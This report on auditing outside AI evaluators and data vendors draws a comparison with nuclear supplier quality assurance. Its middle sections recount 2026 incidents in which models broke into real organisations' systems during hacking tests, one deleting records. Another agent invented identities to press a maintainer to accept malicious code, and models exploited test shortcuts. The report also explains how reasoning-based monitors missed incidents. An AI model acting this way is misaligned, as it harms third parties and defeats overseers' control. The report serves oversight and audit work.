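# Auditing the outside evaluators, data vendors and contractors used in AI safety work

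## Outside evaluators, data vendors and what it means to audit them

Companies that train AI models, known as developers, give some of their work to outsiders. Some test models before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a pathogen. Others write and label training data. This work can give them access to things the public never gets, such as unreleased models and models without the usual protective filters, and their mistakes can do harm before the developer notices. A supplier audit is a planned check by the customer of whether such a firm's practices meet stated requirements.

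### Who the outsiders are

The best known are external evaluators, organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. METR, a non-profit, estimates the length of the tasks a model can finish on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues some aim while hiding it from the people who oversee it. SecureBio, another non-profit, tests what models can do in biology. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaigning non-profit, surveyed developers about outside testing, OpenAI named METR, Apollo, the firm Pattern Labs, and the British and American government institutes. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom says the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Competing developers therefore tend to use the same evaluators, and a weakness in one evaluator can affect several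 of them.

Cyber-testing firms need more care than most evaluators because their tests consist of attacks. OpenAI lists Irregular among its partners for this work. Irregular gives models capture-the-flag tasks, in which the tester hides a short string of text, the flag, behind a security flaw, and the model scores by recovering it.

Government institutes do similar testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. A developer presumably has less power to demand records from a state body than from a firm it pays.

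Red-teamers try to persuade or trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. Some work for specialist firms, but the red-teaming network that OpenAI (2025) describes also includes individual experts, research institutions and civil society groups. An audit checklist written for a company with a compliance department will be poorly suited to an individual expert such as a virologist.

Much less is public about data vendors, the firms that supply training data, labels, human feedback or training tasks, usually through contract workers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on openness, has an entry for a developer's five largest sources of new human-made data and gives the vendor Scale AI as an example of a source. OpenAI's entry reads "Not disclosed". A vendor may never hold a copy of an unreleased model, but its workers see instructions for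 what the model should learn, and sometimes the model's draft answers. Because what they write goes into training, a vendor's errors can end up in the product, while an evaluator's errors spoil a measurement.

Any of these suppliers may hire subcontractors, who have no direct contract with the developer, such as a freelancer who writes test tasks or an agency that recruits labellers. The developer may not know their names. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) shows how finely the work can be divided. It traces who did what when government institutes jointly tested AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) in 2025. Kenyan staff built tasks on fraud and phishing, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the researchers found no documented case of Kenya running a model. These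 institutes were partners, but a commercial contract can hide the same division of work. An auditor who asks only who did the evaluation will then get one name for several different jobs.

### Why developers use them, and what they hand over

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives several reasons for using outside evaluators. They can repeat or review the developer's own tests, apply methods the developer did not choose, and supply expertise or staff it lacks. Few AI companies, for example, have a permanent team of weapons biologists. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on incentives. Staff facing a launch date come under pressure to narrow a safety test or sign it off early, and close-knit teams dismiss their own doubts.

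The access an outside evaluator receives depends on what it is testing. To measure the full extent of a model's capabilities, an evaluator needs a version whose refusals don't interfere with the test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving cyber and biology testers early checkpoints (copies of a model saved before its release), both with and without safety mitigations. A panel of experts worked through biological scenarios with a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI had trained to answer any request, however harmful. Red-teamers, by contrast, need a model with its safeguards switched on, because they are attacking those safeguards. Evaluators who look for deception have received the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

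Some outside evaluators need little access to the model because they review the developer's own tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, it retrained a copy to find the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment to repeat that test, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers, and changed the procedure on their advice.

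Access of this depth is uncommon. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators work with the same public access as ordinary users. Evaluators can also be short of time. SecureBio disclosed that it got four business days to test the Astra model, after agreeing with OpenAI on five. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more, NPR reported.

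In return, the outsiders accept conditions. At OpenAI, they sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and the payment never depends on the result. It calls the tester the "Supplier" in the contract excerpts it has published. The Frontier Model Forum also wants assessors to show they can handle privileged access responsibly before they receive it, which already amounts to a small supplier audit.

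### First-party, second-party and third-party audits

ANSI, the American standards institute, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging it against set criteria, a definition it takes from the international standards body ISO. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies audits by who performs them.

In a first-party audit an organisation examines itself, as when an evaluation firm's quality manager checks whether engineers followed the firm's rules for storing access keys. In a second-party audit a customer examines a supplier. Lawfare's *Enforcement of Cybersecurity Regulations* gives the example of a clothing brand that inspects its suppliers' factories for compliance with labour and safety laws. In a third-party audit the examiner is independent of both customer and supplier, as when an accreditation body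 assesses a testing laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for such laboratories.

A developer that audits its evaluator or data vendor is conducting a second-party audit, like the clothing brand inspecting its garment supplier. The developer's audit is awkward in a way the brand's is not, because the supplier's job may be to find fault with the developer.

People use "third-party" more loosely than these definitions allow. Lawfare reserves the term for auditors who have no interest in the outcome and take no payment from the organisation they examine. It would class many third-party audits as first-party, because an auditor whom the client picks and pays has much the same incentives as an employee. By that standard, part of what AI companies call third-party evaluation would not qualify. The looser usage is too well established to change, but an auditor can infer from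 "third-party evaluator" only that the firm is outside the developer, not that anyone independent has checked the firm.

### Two meanings of "AI auditing"

In most public debate, AI auditing means that outsiders audit the developer. Brundage and colleagues likewise use "frontier AI auditing" to mean that outside experts, with deep access to non-public information, verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against standards. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples.

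Auditing the evaluator reverses these roles. METR would then be the organisation under examination, and the auditor would ask whether it had permission for the access it used, whether its staff could do the work and whether it kept adequate records. A good result in one kind of audit doesn't imply a good result in the other. An evaluator with well-kept servers and complete logs may conclude that a model is dangerous, and a careful developer may hire a tester who leaves a machine open to the internet.

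An evaluation is also narrower than an audit of either kind. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model or an organisation, and verification as confirming that a specific claim is true. In their account, an audit may draw on both. Testing a model on hacking tasks, for example, is an evaluation but not in itself an audit.

### One evaluation, from contract to report

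Suppose a developer hires a cyber-testing firm to find out whether an unreleased model could break into a small office network unaided. The contract specifies the model version, the safeguards the developer will switch off, what the firm may let the model do, and on which machines. The contract gives the firm authorisation, which is recorded permission for a named party to use specified access for specified actions on specified systems.

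Before testing the model, the firm writes down what it wants to measure and picks its tasks. It can draw on *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The guidance is for simpler tests than this one, but the network holds that its practices also apply to many tests of agents. Following the network's rule of thumb, the firm divides its 50 tasks into 3 to explore by hand, 35 for tuning its prompts and tools, and 12 that nobody looks at until the final measurement. If it reported results on the tasks it had used for tuning, the score would partly reflect tuning to those particular tasks.

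Next the firm builds the test environment, which consists of the computers, network, tools and instructions for the evaluation. A few virtual servers simulate the office, and one of them has the security flaw with the flag behind it. The model works through what OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls the harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the servers, tracks its progress and lets it try again after a mistake. If the firm intends to isolate the environment from outside systems, it is a sandbox. The isolation can fail, and OpenAI has disclosed that a configuration error gave models in some of Irregular's supposedly isolated tests access to the public internet.

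A run is one attempt by the model at one task. With 12 tasks and 5 attempts at each, the firm has 60 runs. The model recovers the flag in 24 of them, a success rate of 40%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "testing run" to mean a whole set of evaluations, so an auditor should find out which sense a report uses.

Someone then reads the logs and finds that in 6 of the 24 successes the model never used the security flaw, because an engineer had left a setup file containing the flag on the server. If the firm counts those runs as failures, the model succeeded in 18 of 60, or 30%. If it discards them, the figure is 18 of 54, about 33%. Either is defensible as long as the firm says which one it is reporting. The firm could also delete the file and run those tasks again. Corrections like this can be large. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could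 handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in the tests in some of its successes, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The firm can make the correction only because it kept a run record, the stored evidence of each run. The network advises evaluators to keep the model's inputs and outputs, its interactions with the environment, the model version, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. It also advises them to label each log so that debugging runs are not mistaken for final ones. These records are enough for a scientist to interpret or reproduce the score. An auditor also needs records of network traffic and approvals, because a transcript of the model's commands may miss something that left the machine and will not show who agreed to turn off a safeguard.

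Finally, the firm writes its report. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to describe the claim they tested, the model and its harness, the budget they allowed, and their checks for shortcuts and other distortions. The budget can change the result considerably. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. The 30% in the example therefore applies only to one model with one harness and one budget, and the model might do better with a larger budget. The developer reviews the draft for confidential material and factual errors, and may then put a summary in the system card, the document that accompanies a model's release.

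### Three questions for the auditor

An auditor who visits the cyber-testing firm a month later has three things to find out, starting with whether the firm was authorised. For any access the firm used, someone should be able to produce a permission dated before that use. The contract may cover the firm's own staff but not the freelancer who set up the servers. The developer can allow the firm to use its model, but it cannot consent to an attack on someone else's computer.

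The firm's competence is harder to judge, because reputation and past reports are weak evidence about particular people on a particular job. People who are excellent at writing attack tasks may be poor at isolating a network. The leftover setup file counts against the firm, since a search of the servers before the first run would probably have found it. However, the firm caught the error in its own logs, which counts in its favour.

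Finally, the auditor checks whether the firm's records can prove what it did. The auditor picks one of the 60 runs and asks to see the model version, the commands, the traffic and the approval. If the firm cannot produce them, the run may still have gone well, but nobody can show that it did, and the developer has only the firm's word for what its unreleased model was doing.

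## The 2026 test failures at a shared evaluator

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the computers of real organisations while taking hacking tests. All the tests came from one firm, Irregular, which had designed them as simulations. Nobody is known to have noticed before Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, about six months after the earliest known break-in.

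### What the four developers disclosed

The first and fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. The company searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had entered somebody else's systems. Anthropic counts these as three incidents because four of the runs hit the same organisation. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments that Irregular ran.

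In the four related runs, a model called Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it concluded that the system was real and carried on. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public software repository. The package stayed there for about an hour, 15 outside machines installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model failed to reach its assigned target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped once it concluded, in its written reasoning, that the system was real.

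In September, a longer assessment by Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic had used an AI agent for its July search, which missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while collecting material for METR, which was to review the incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further case as serious. The assessment also made the Opus 4.7 incident look worse, because it reported that the model had deleted records as well as copying them. The July account had left out the deletion.

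OpenAI published its statement on 4 August, six days after Irregular told it of the problem. One of OpenAI's models had exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site. OpenAI did not give the dates of the tests or the number of runs.

Meta confirmed its case to reporters on 5 August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, much as in the earlier cases. Mann had first reported the story in The Information, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. He identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the other company's internal systems, though the claim of alteration rests on one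 unnamed source.

Google said nothing in public until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. One of the three had the same name as the test's fictional target, and Gemini guessed a password there, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. In the other two cases, the model searched the web for the fictional company's name and found other companies' credentials in public repositories. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that it kept quiet because Gemini had stopped by itself each time and the company's safety checks had worked as intended. That explanation is generous, because Gemini stopped only after it had got in, and the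 test environment had failed to isolate it.

### From a misunderstanding to a break-in

The companies give slightly different accounts of the cause. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, while Meta describes a misconfiguration by Irregular. An auditor would treat these as different failures. If Irregular and the AI company had agreed in writing that an exercise would have no internet access, and an engineer left a route open, Irregular broke the agreement. It could not have done so if they never settled the point.

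Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives some support to both versions. The firm calls the access unintentional, but says that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. It also promises a clearer process for agreeing on each exercise's setup and assumptions with customers, which suggests that the old process could leave these details unclear. None of the three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular) quotes a specification for any of the environments.

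Whatever the cause, the test machines had a live internet connection, so the models had no barrier to break through. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point, because the models had not "escaped" from anything. A basic check would have been to try loading a public web page from one of the test machines before the first run. Anthropic lists validating every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

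Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but Irregular had configured a network that gave them access, and apparently nobody compared the two. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. A model that came across a real company could therefore conclude that the company must be part of the simulation.

It is now less clear how far that false statement excuses the models. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, but by September it had changed its mind. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run one at a time, the copies labelled 79% of the outputs as likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion at only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic now refers to biased reasoning and to recklessness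 in pursuit of the task.

In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an auditor should not accept a sentence about scope at the top of the prompt as a substitute for a closed network, though the sentence is still worth including.

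Two further faults led the models to go beyond the simulated target. First, Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the target it was supposed to attack, and the research model could not reach it at all. Second, in one exercise, the fictional company's name matched a real domain. Irregular says it normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but the real site was obscure and the check missed it. The firm had also given the models the simulated target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs they stayed there, but in a handful they went to the real site. Irregular points out that new domains appear all the time, so a name that is free when an engineer chooses it can clash with a real one a few months later.

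The monitoring then failed. Irregular says this was because logs from a hacking test are full of hacking, so ordinary detection tools flag nearly everything, and because the incidents came late in the simulations, often after hundreds of turns. This reasonably explains why the models' commands were hard to interpret, but it is less convincing about network traffic. In an environment that should have no internet access, a connection to any public address (apart from the link to the model itself) is a fault, whatever the model is doing.

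Anthropic could have caught the problem too. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Better software may not prevent such misses. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated that description as true.

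The short timetable probably made matters worse. Irregular says that testing a model before release typically takes at least thousands of simulations and usually has to be done in 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic's longest affected run took 34 hours. If it had to fit a 48-hour turnaround, at most 14 hours were left to read it and do everything else.

### How rare the incidents were, and how long they went unnoticed

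Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The two figures are compatible but probably don't measure the same thing. Anthropic counted cyber evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and did not say that all of them were Irregular's. Irregular gave no total and did not define "advanced". Adding the January run to Anthropic's six would give the wrong rate, because that run came from a batch of transcripts outside the original 141,006.

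An average also doesn't show how the cases cluster. Four of Anthropic's first six runs came from a single exercise, so the rate for that exercise must have been well above the overall rate. More importantly, both companies counted only the runs in which a model attacked an outsider. The control had failed in every run with an open connection, even if the model never used it, and neither company has published the number of those runs.

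Anthropic dated the earliest of its first three incidents to April, which would mean that the problem went unnoticed for about three months. The January incident, which Anthropic did not find until August at the earliest, doubles that to about six months. Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that its models had broken out of one of its own test environments and into the AI platform Hugging Face. No alarm at Irregular or Anthropic had led to the search. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

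Anthropic had kept the run records for months before it checked them for incidents. When it did, it identified the first three within a day, and the records were good enough to reconstruct what had happened. An auditor who asked only whether the records existed would have found no problem.

### Whether it was all one problem

Irregular says that the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue that Anthropic reported on 30 July, and that this issue came from a single evaluation scenario. The first claim is better supported than the second.

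OpenAI's case fits both. It involved a fictional name that matched a real domain, and Irregular says that models from several customers targeted the same site. Meta's case may well fit too, although Meta's statement doesn't mention a name. But Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Only the Opus 4.7 incident involved the shared name, so Irregular's claim doesn't describe everything Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular says its post is mainly about that incident, so it may not have meant the claim to cover the other two.

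Google's disclosure makes the claim even harder to accept as worded. An Irregular spokesperson told reporters that this was the same problem again. One of Gemini's three break-ins did follow from a shared name, but the other two began with a search for the fictional company and ended in the systems of companies whose credentials were public. Irregular mentions a model that ended up on a similarly named website and found published credentials there. That could be one of these cases, but nobody has confirmed it.

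The timing of Irregular's post also conflicts with the firm's account of it. Irregular had published the post by mid-August and said it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers. But ETV Bharat reports that Irregular told every affected laboratory in late July, and Google made no public comment until September. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular says it allowed time for "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures, which is closer to what happened.

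The scenarios differed, but all the cases involved an open connection in environments from one supplier. Retiring a scenario can fix a fault in that scenario, but a fault in how a firm sets up its networks means rechecking every exercise, including those that have never caused trouble. Irregular's reported response fits a network setup fault. It has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

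One engineer's choice of a company name led to an incident for at least two competing developers. Because several developers' models attacked the same website, adding up the victims in the separate disclosures would count some of them twice.

### A government evaluator that left the internet on deliberately

In the last week of July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident, unconnected with Irregular. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. Agents running Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused,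 and AISI has found no resulting harm.

In this case AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. An auditor who compared the environment with its specification would have found that they matched. The weakness was in AISI's decision to run the tests this way. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

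A mistake in the task prompt also led the agent, in some runs, to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain what they could do on the open internet. OpenAI's model also reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, so tests of competing models had begun to interfere with each other.

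Unsanctioned behaviour was far more common than at Irregular. It appeared in 10 runs, or 8% of the total. One of these involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the other nine involved Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, giving it a rate of 21%. These are small numbers from one difficult exercise, but they are a reason not to treat one in 10,000 as a property of the models, since the rate seems to depend heavily on the task and the network.

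AISI noticed its problem much sooner. Its general security monitoring picked up unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The detection was partly luck, because the monitoring wasn't built to watch evaluations and the agent happened to use an anonymity network that stood out. But AISI didn't tell OpenAI, the developer, until 3 August, six days after the discovery, whereas Irregular had told OpenAI about its own problem two days after hearing from Anthropic.

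### Pauses, notifications and restarts

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations it then knew about, although one was hard to reach. By September it had notified everyone affected by the four incidents. Irregular disabled the exercise with the shared name and reviewed its logs. OpenAI reported that Irregular also paused the evaluations concerned. Google's security chief, Heather Adkins, said in a statement carried by Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* (2026) that Google had made sure the three organisations affected in its case knew.

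At least Anthropic had resumed testing by the end of August. It restarted its internal evaluations with new monitoring. It let outside evaluations resume after asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The first is to use a sealed network by default. The request appears to cover AISI as well as commercial firms. On 4 August, OpenAI had announced its own review of how it agrees scope, internet access and stop conditions with outside testers.

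The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that misconfigurations with testing partners were unacceptable when the stakes are this high, and urged federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure. Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic on 10 August and received a reply on 24 August. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had released no logs and had not fully answered most of his questions, and he set a deadline of 15 September.

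Several of his questions are ones a supplier auditor would ask. He asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unexpected outgoing traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and whose job it was to read them. Finally, he asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The September assessment answered that question by disclosing a fourth incident. It also provided the Mythos 5 transcript and the results of the follow-up experiments he had asked about.

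Two promised documents should eventually provide more information. Anthropic has signed an eight-week agreement, which can be extended, giving METR access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic was still planning the review on 31 August, so METR's work could well last until late October or beyond. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident. Irregular has promised an open white paper on how to run cyber evaluations safely. It is not established whether METR's findings or the white paper have been published.

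### The audit question for each failed step

Most of the questions below concern the Irregular cases. The last comes from AISI's.

| Failed step | Audit question that should have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Developer and evaluator misunderstood each other about the setup | Can both firms produce the same dated specification for this exercise, and does it settle whether the environment may reach the internet? |
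| The connection was open | Who tried to reach a public address from inside the environment before the first run, and where is the result? |
| The prompt denied internet access and set no limits | Who compared the prompt with the actual network, and which systems does the prompt allow the model to touch? |
| Models could not reach the simulated target | Who completed this version of the exercise by the intended route before the model attempted it? |
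| The fictional name matched a real domain | When did someone last check every invented name against registered domains? |
| Nobody acted on the outgoing traffic | Who reads the network logs, how soon after a run, and does a deliberate test connection set off an alert? |
| Thousands of simulations had to fit into two or three days | How many hours did the schedule leave for review, and what share of the runs did anyone examine? |
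| The first search missed a batch of transcripts | How does the developer know that its list of runs is complete? |
| AISI did not revisit its decision to allow internet access | Who last approved internet access for this evaluation, on what date and for which model? |

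## How nuclear operators qualify and audit suppliers

Meta answered questions about its hacking test by pointing to a misconfiguration at Irregular. An American nuclear operator could not settle the matter by citing a supplier's mistake. It may hire others to design, inspect or test its safety equipment, and even to run its quality programme, but it remains responsible for that programme. This rule dates from 1970 and appears in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, known in the industry as Appendix B. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces it.

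### What Appendix B requires

Appendix B sets 18 criteria for work that affects the equipment meant to prevent serious accidents or limit their consequences. It covers services such as testing as well as hardware. The first criterion establishes who is responsible and requires that the people who check quality have enough authority to raise problems and enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety.

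Criterion VII covers purchases. Depending on the purchase, the operator can evaluate a supplier before choosing it, obtain objective evidence of quality from it, inspect at the supplier's site and examine the product on delivery. Documents showing that equipment meets the purchase requirements must be at the plant before anyone installs or uses it. The operator must also reassess suppliers at intervals that fit the importance, complexity and quantity of what they provide. These controls extend to subcontractors because Criterion IV requires purchase documents to include the necessary quality requirements, whether the operator or one of its contractors is buying.

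Criterion XVI requires the operator to promptly identify and correct any defect or failure. If the problem is significant, the operator must also find the cause, act to prevent a repeat, and report the cause and the action to management. Withdrawing a faulty test exercise would correct the defect but would not meet these further requirements.

The records criterion requires each inspection record to identify who made the observation, the type of observation, the result, whether the result was acceptable, and the action taken on any deficiency. Operators must also keep evidence of staff qualifications and be able to retrieve all these records.

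Finally, Criterion XVIII requires planned and periodic audits. Trained people with no direct responsibility for the area being audited carry them out using written procedures or checklists, and re-audit deficient areas where necessary. They must judge both whether staff comply with the programme and whether it is effective, so confirming that the right forms exist is not enough.

Appendix B sets no fixed interval between audits and does not define a competent auditor. Operators get those details from NQA-1, the nuclear quality standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The regulator, the NRC, publishes a guide called *Quality Assurance Program Criteria (Design and Construction)*, which describes methods that its staff accept as meeting Appendix B. The NRC has used successive editions of this guide to endorse versions of NQA-1, with conditions.

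### From first evaluation to removal

When a nuclear operator wants to buy safety valves from a manufacturer it has never used, its staff review the manufacturer's record with similar products, read its quality manual and visit the factory to check whether people follow the manual. If the result is satisfactory, the operator adds the manufacturer to its approved supplier list. The approval is normally limited, for example to one factory and one family of valves. An order for pumps, or for the same valves from another of the manufacturer's factories, would then need a new evaluation.

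The purchase order then adds specific duties to the supplier's general approval. It sets the technical requirements, specifies which quality programme applies, and gives the operator access to the factory and its records, including those of subcontractors. It can set hold points, which work may not pass until the operator's representative agrees. It must also specify when the federal defect-reporting rules, known as Part 21, apply (eCFR, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*).

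Nuclear operators usually audit each supplier at least once every three years. In the years between audits, they also make a documented evaluation based on delivery inspections, defect notices, the supplier's corrective actions and other plants' experience with the same product. Without these yearly reviews, a factory could lose its experienced inspectors a month after an audit and no customer might notice for nearly three years. Simple, standard items that the operator can check fully on delivery may not need an audit.

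NQA-1 also sets the qualifications of the lead auditor, who runs the audit and signs the report. A candidate must have taken part in at least five quality audits in the previous three years, including one nuclear audit in the last year. Candidates must also be trained in the standard and in audit technique, and pass an examination. The employer then reviews their proficiency every year, and anyone who has let it lapse for two years must retrain, take another examination and take part in another nuclear audit. These requirements cover auditing skill rather than technical subjects such as valve metallurgy, so the lead auditor brings a technical specialist when the work calls for one.

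Suppose the audit team discovers that the valve maker sent 36 valve bodies to an unapproved heat-treatment shop, and 30 of them have already gone to customers. The valve maker can set aside the six still in its warehouse that afternoon, but the finding stays open. The company also has to tell the customers who hold the other 30, establish whether the heat treatment was sound, and find out how a buyer was able to place the order. If the purchasing software let staff choose any shop, a reminder to be more careful probably won't prevent a repeat, but blocking unapproved shops in the software might. The auditors can test the block on their next visit by trying to place such an order.

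An operator that doubts the response can restrict the supplier to certain products, inspect every delivery, or remove the supplier from the list. Removal only stops new orders, so someone still has to decide what to do about each of the 30 valve bodies already in a plant.

### Shared audits through NUPIC

A valve maker with 20 nuclear customers could face 20 audits in three years, all covering much the same questions. American utilities avoid this through NUPIC, a joint procurement body they set up in 1989, which some foreign utilities have also joined. One member leads each audit, others contribute staff, and the team works from a common checklist and shares its report with the other members.

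Each operator is still responsible for its suppliers when an audit is shared, so it has to read the report and decide whether the team covered what it buys. If the team examined the manufacturer's steel valves and the operator buys bronze ones, the operator may have to check those itself. A joint team can spend more time and use better specialists than most single customers could, and a supplier finds it harder to dismiss a finding that all its customers will see. But when the team overlooks something, every member that relies on its report overlooks it too.

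### Accepting an ordinary product for safety use

Nuclear plants need products from many firms that sell little to the industry and see no reason to run an Appendix B programme for it. Plants can still use these products through commercial-grade dedication. NRC's *Commercial-Grade Dedication* describes this as an acceptance process that gives reasonable assurance that an ordinary item will perform its safety function. The item then counts as equivalent to one made under Appendix B. The plant operator can do the work itself or use another organisation, which the rules call a dedicating entity.

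The method depends on choosing the item's critical characteristics. The eCFR defines these as the important design, material and performance characteristics that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that the item will perform its safety function. For a relay that must start a cooling pump during an earthquake, they might include the lowest voltage at which it operates, its closing time, the current its contacts can carry and its behaviour under shaking. The colour of the casing is irrelevant, and the part number may not qualify either. According to NRC's *Part 21 Rulemaking*, newer industry guidance clarifies that attributes that identify a product are not necessarily critical characteristics.

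That guidance came from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, whose original guideline dates from the 1980s. EPRI's *Guideline for the Acceptance of Commercial-Grade Items in Nuclear Safety-Related Applications* (2014) revised it and clarified that dedication can begin only after the design is complete and accepted. Otherwise the engineer is choosing characteristics without knowing what the relay must do. Where design information is incomplete, the engineer can work through how the item might fail and what each failure would cause.

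There are four accepted ways to verify the characteristics. The first is special tests and inspections, usually after delivery, such as measuring the relay's closing time on a bench. The second is a commercial-grade survey, in which the buyer visits the manufacturer and checks its controls over those characteristics. The survey is narrower than an Appendix B audit, and good general procedures aren't enough if they leave those characteristics uncontrolled. The third is source verification, in which the buyer's representative watches the manufacture or testing of the actual batch. The fourth is to rely on the documented performance of the supplier or item, but the NRC has cautioned operators since 1989 against using this method alone.

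Buyers often combine these methods. Bench tests would verify the relay's voltage and timing but provide little evidence of whether the manufacturer had switched to a cheaper spring alloy that weakens after five years. To check that, the buyer would want a survey of how the manufacturer controls changes to its materials. A good performance record could even mislead the buyer, since it would cover only relays made with the old alloy.

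Deciding how much checking is enough takes judgement. EFCOG's *Procurement Engineering Task Team FAQ*, from a group of contractors that run US Energy Department sites, advises varying the degree of verification with factors such as the likelihood and consequences of failure. The engineer must document the factors behind the choice, so an auditor can dispute it.

### A calibration laboratory with no nuclear programme

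Services go through the same process. For example, a plant might use a portable reference gauge to check the pressure sensors in a safety system, and send the gauge to an outside laboratory once a year for calibration. The laboratory serves hospitals and factories and has never had a nuclear quality programme. If the gauge reads falsely, every sensor checked against it could be set wrongly, so the operator can't treat the calibration as a routine purchase.

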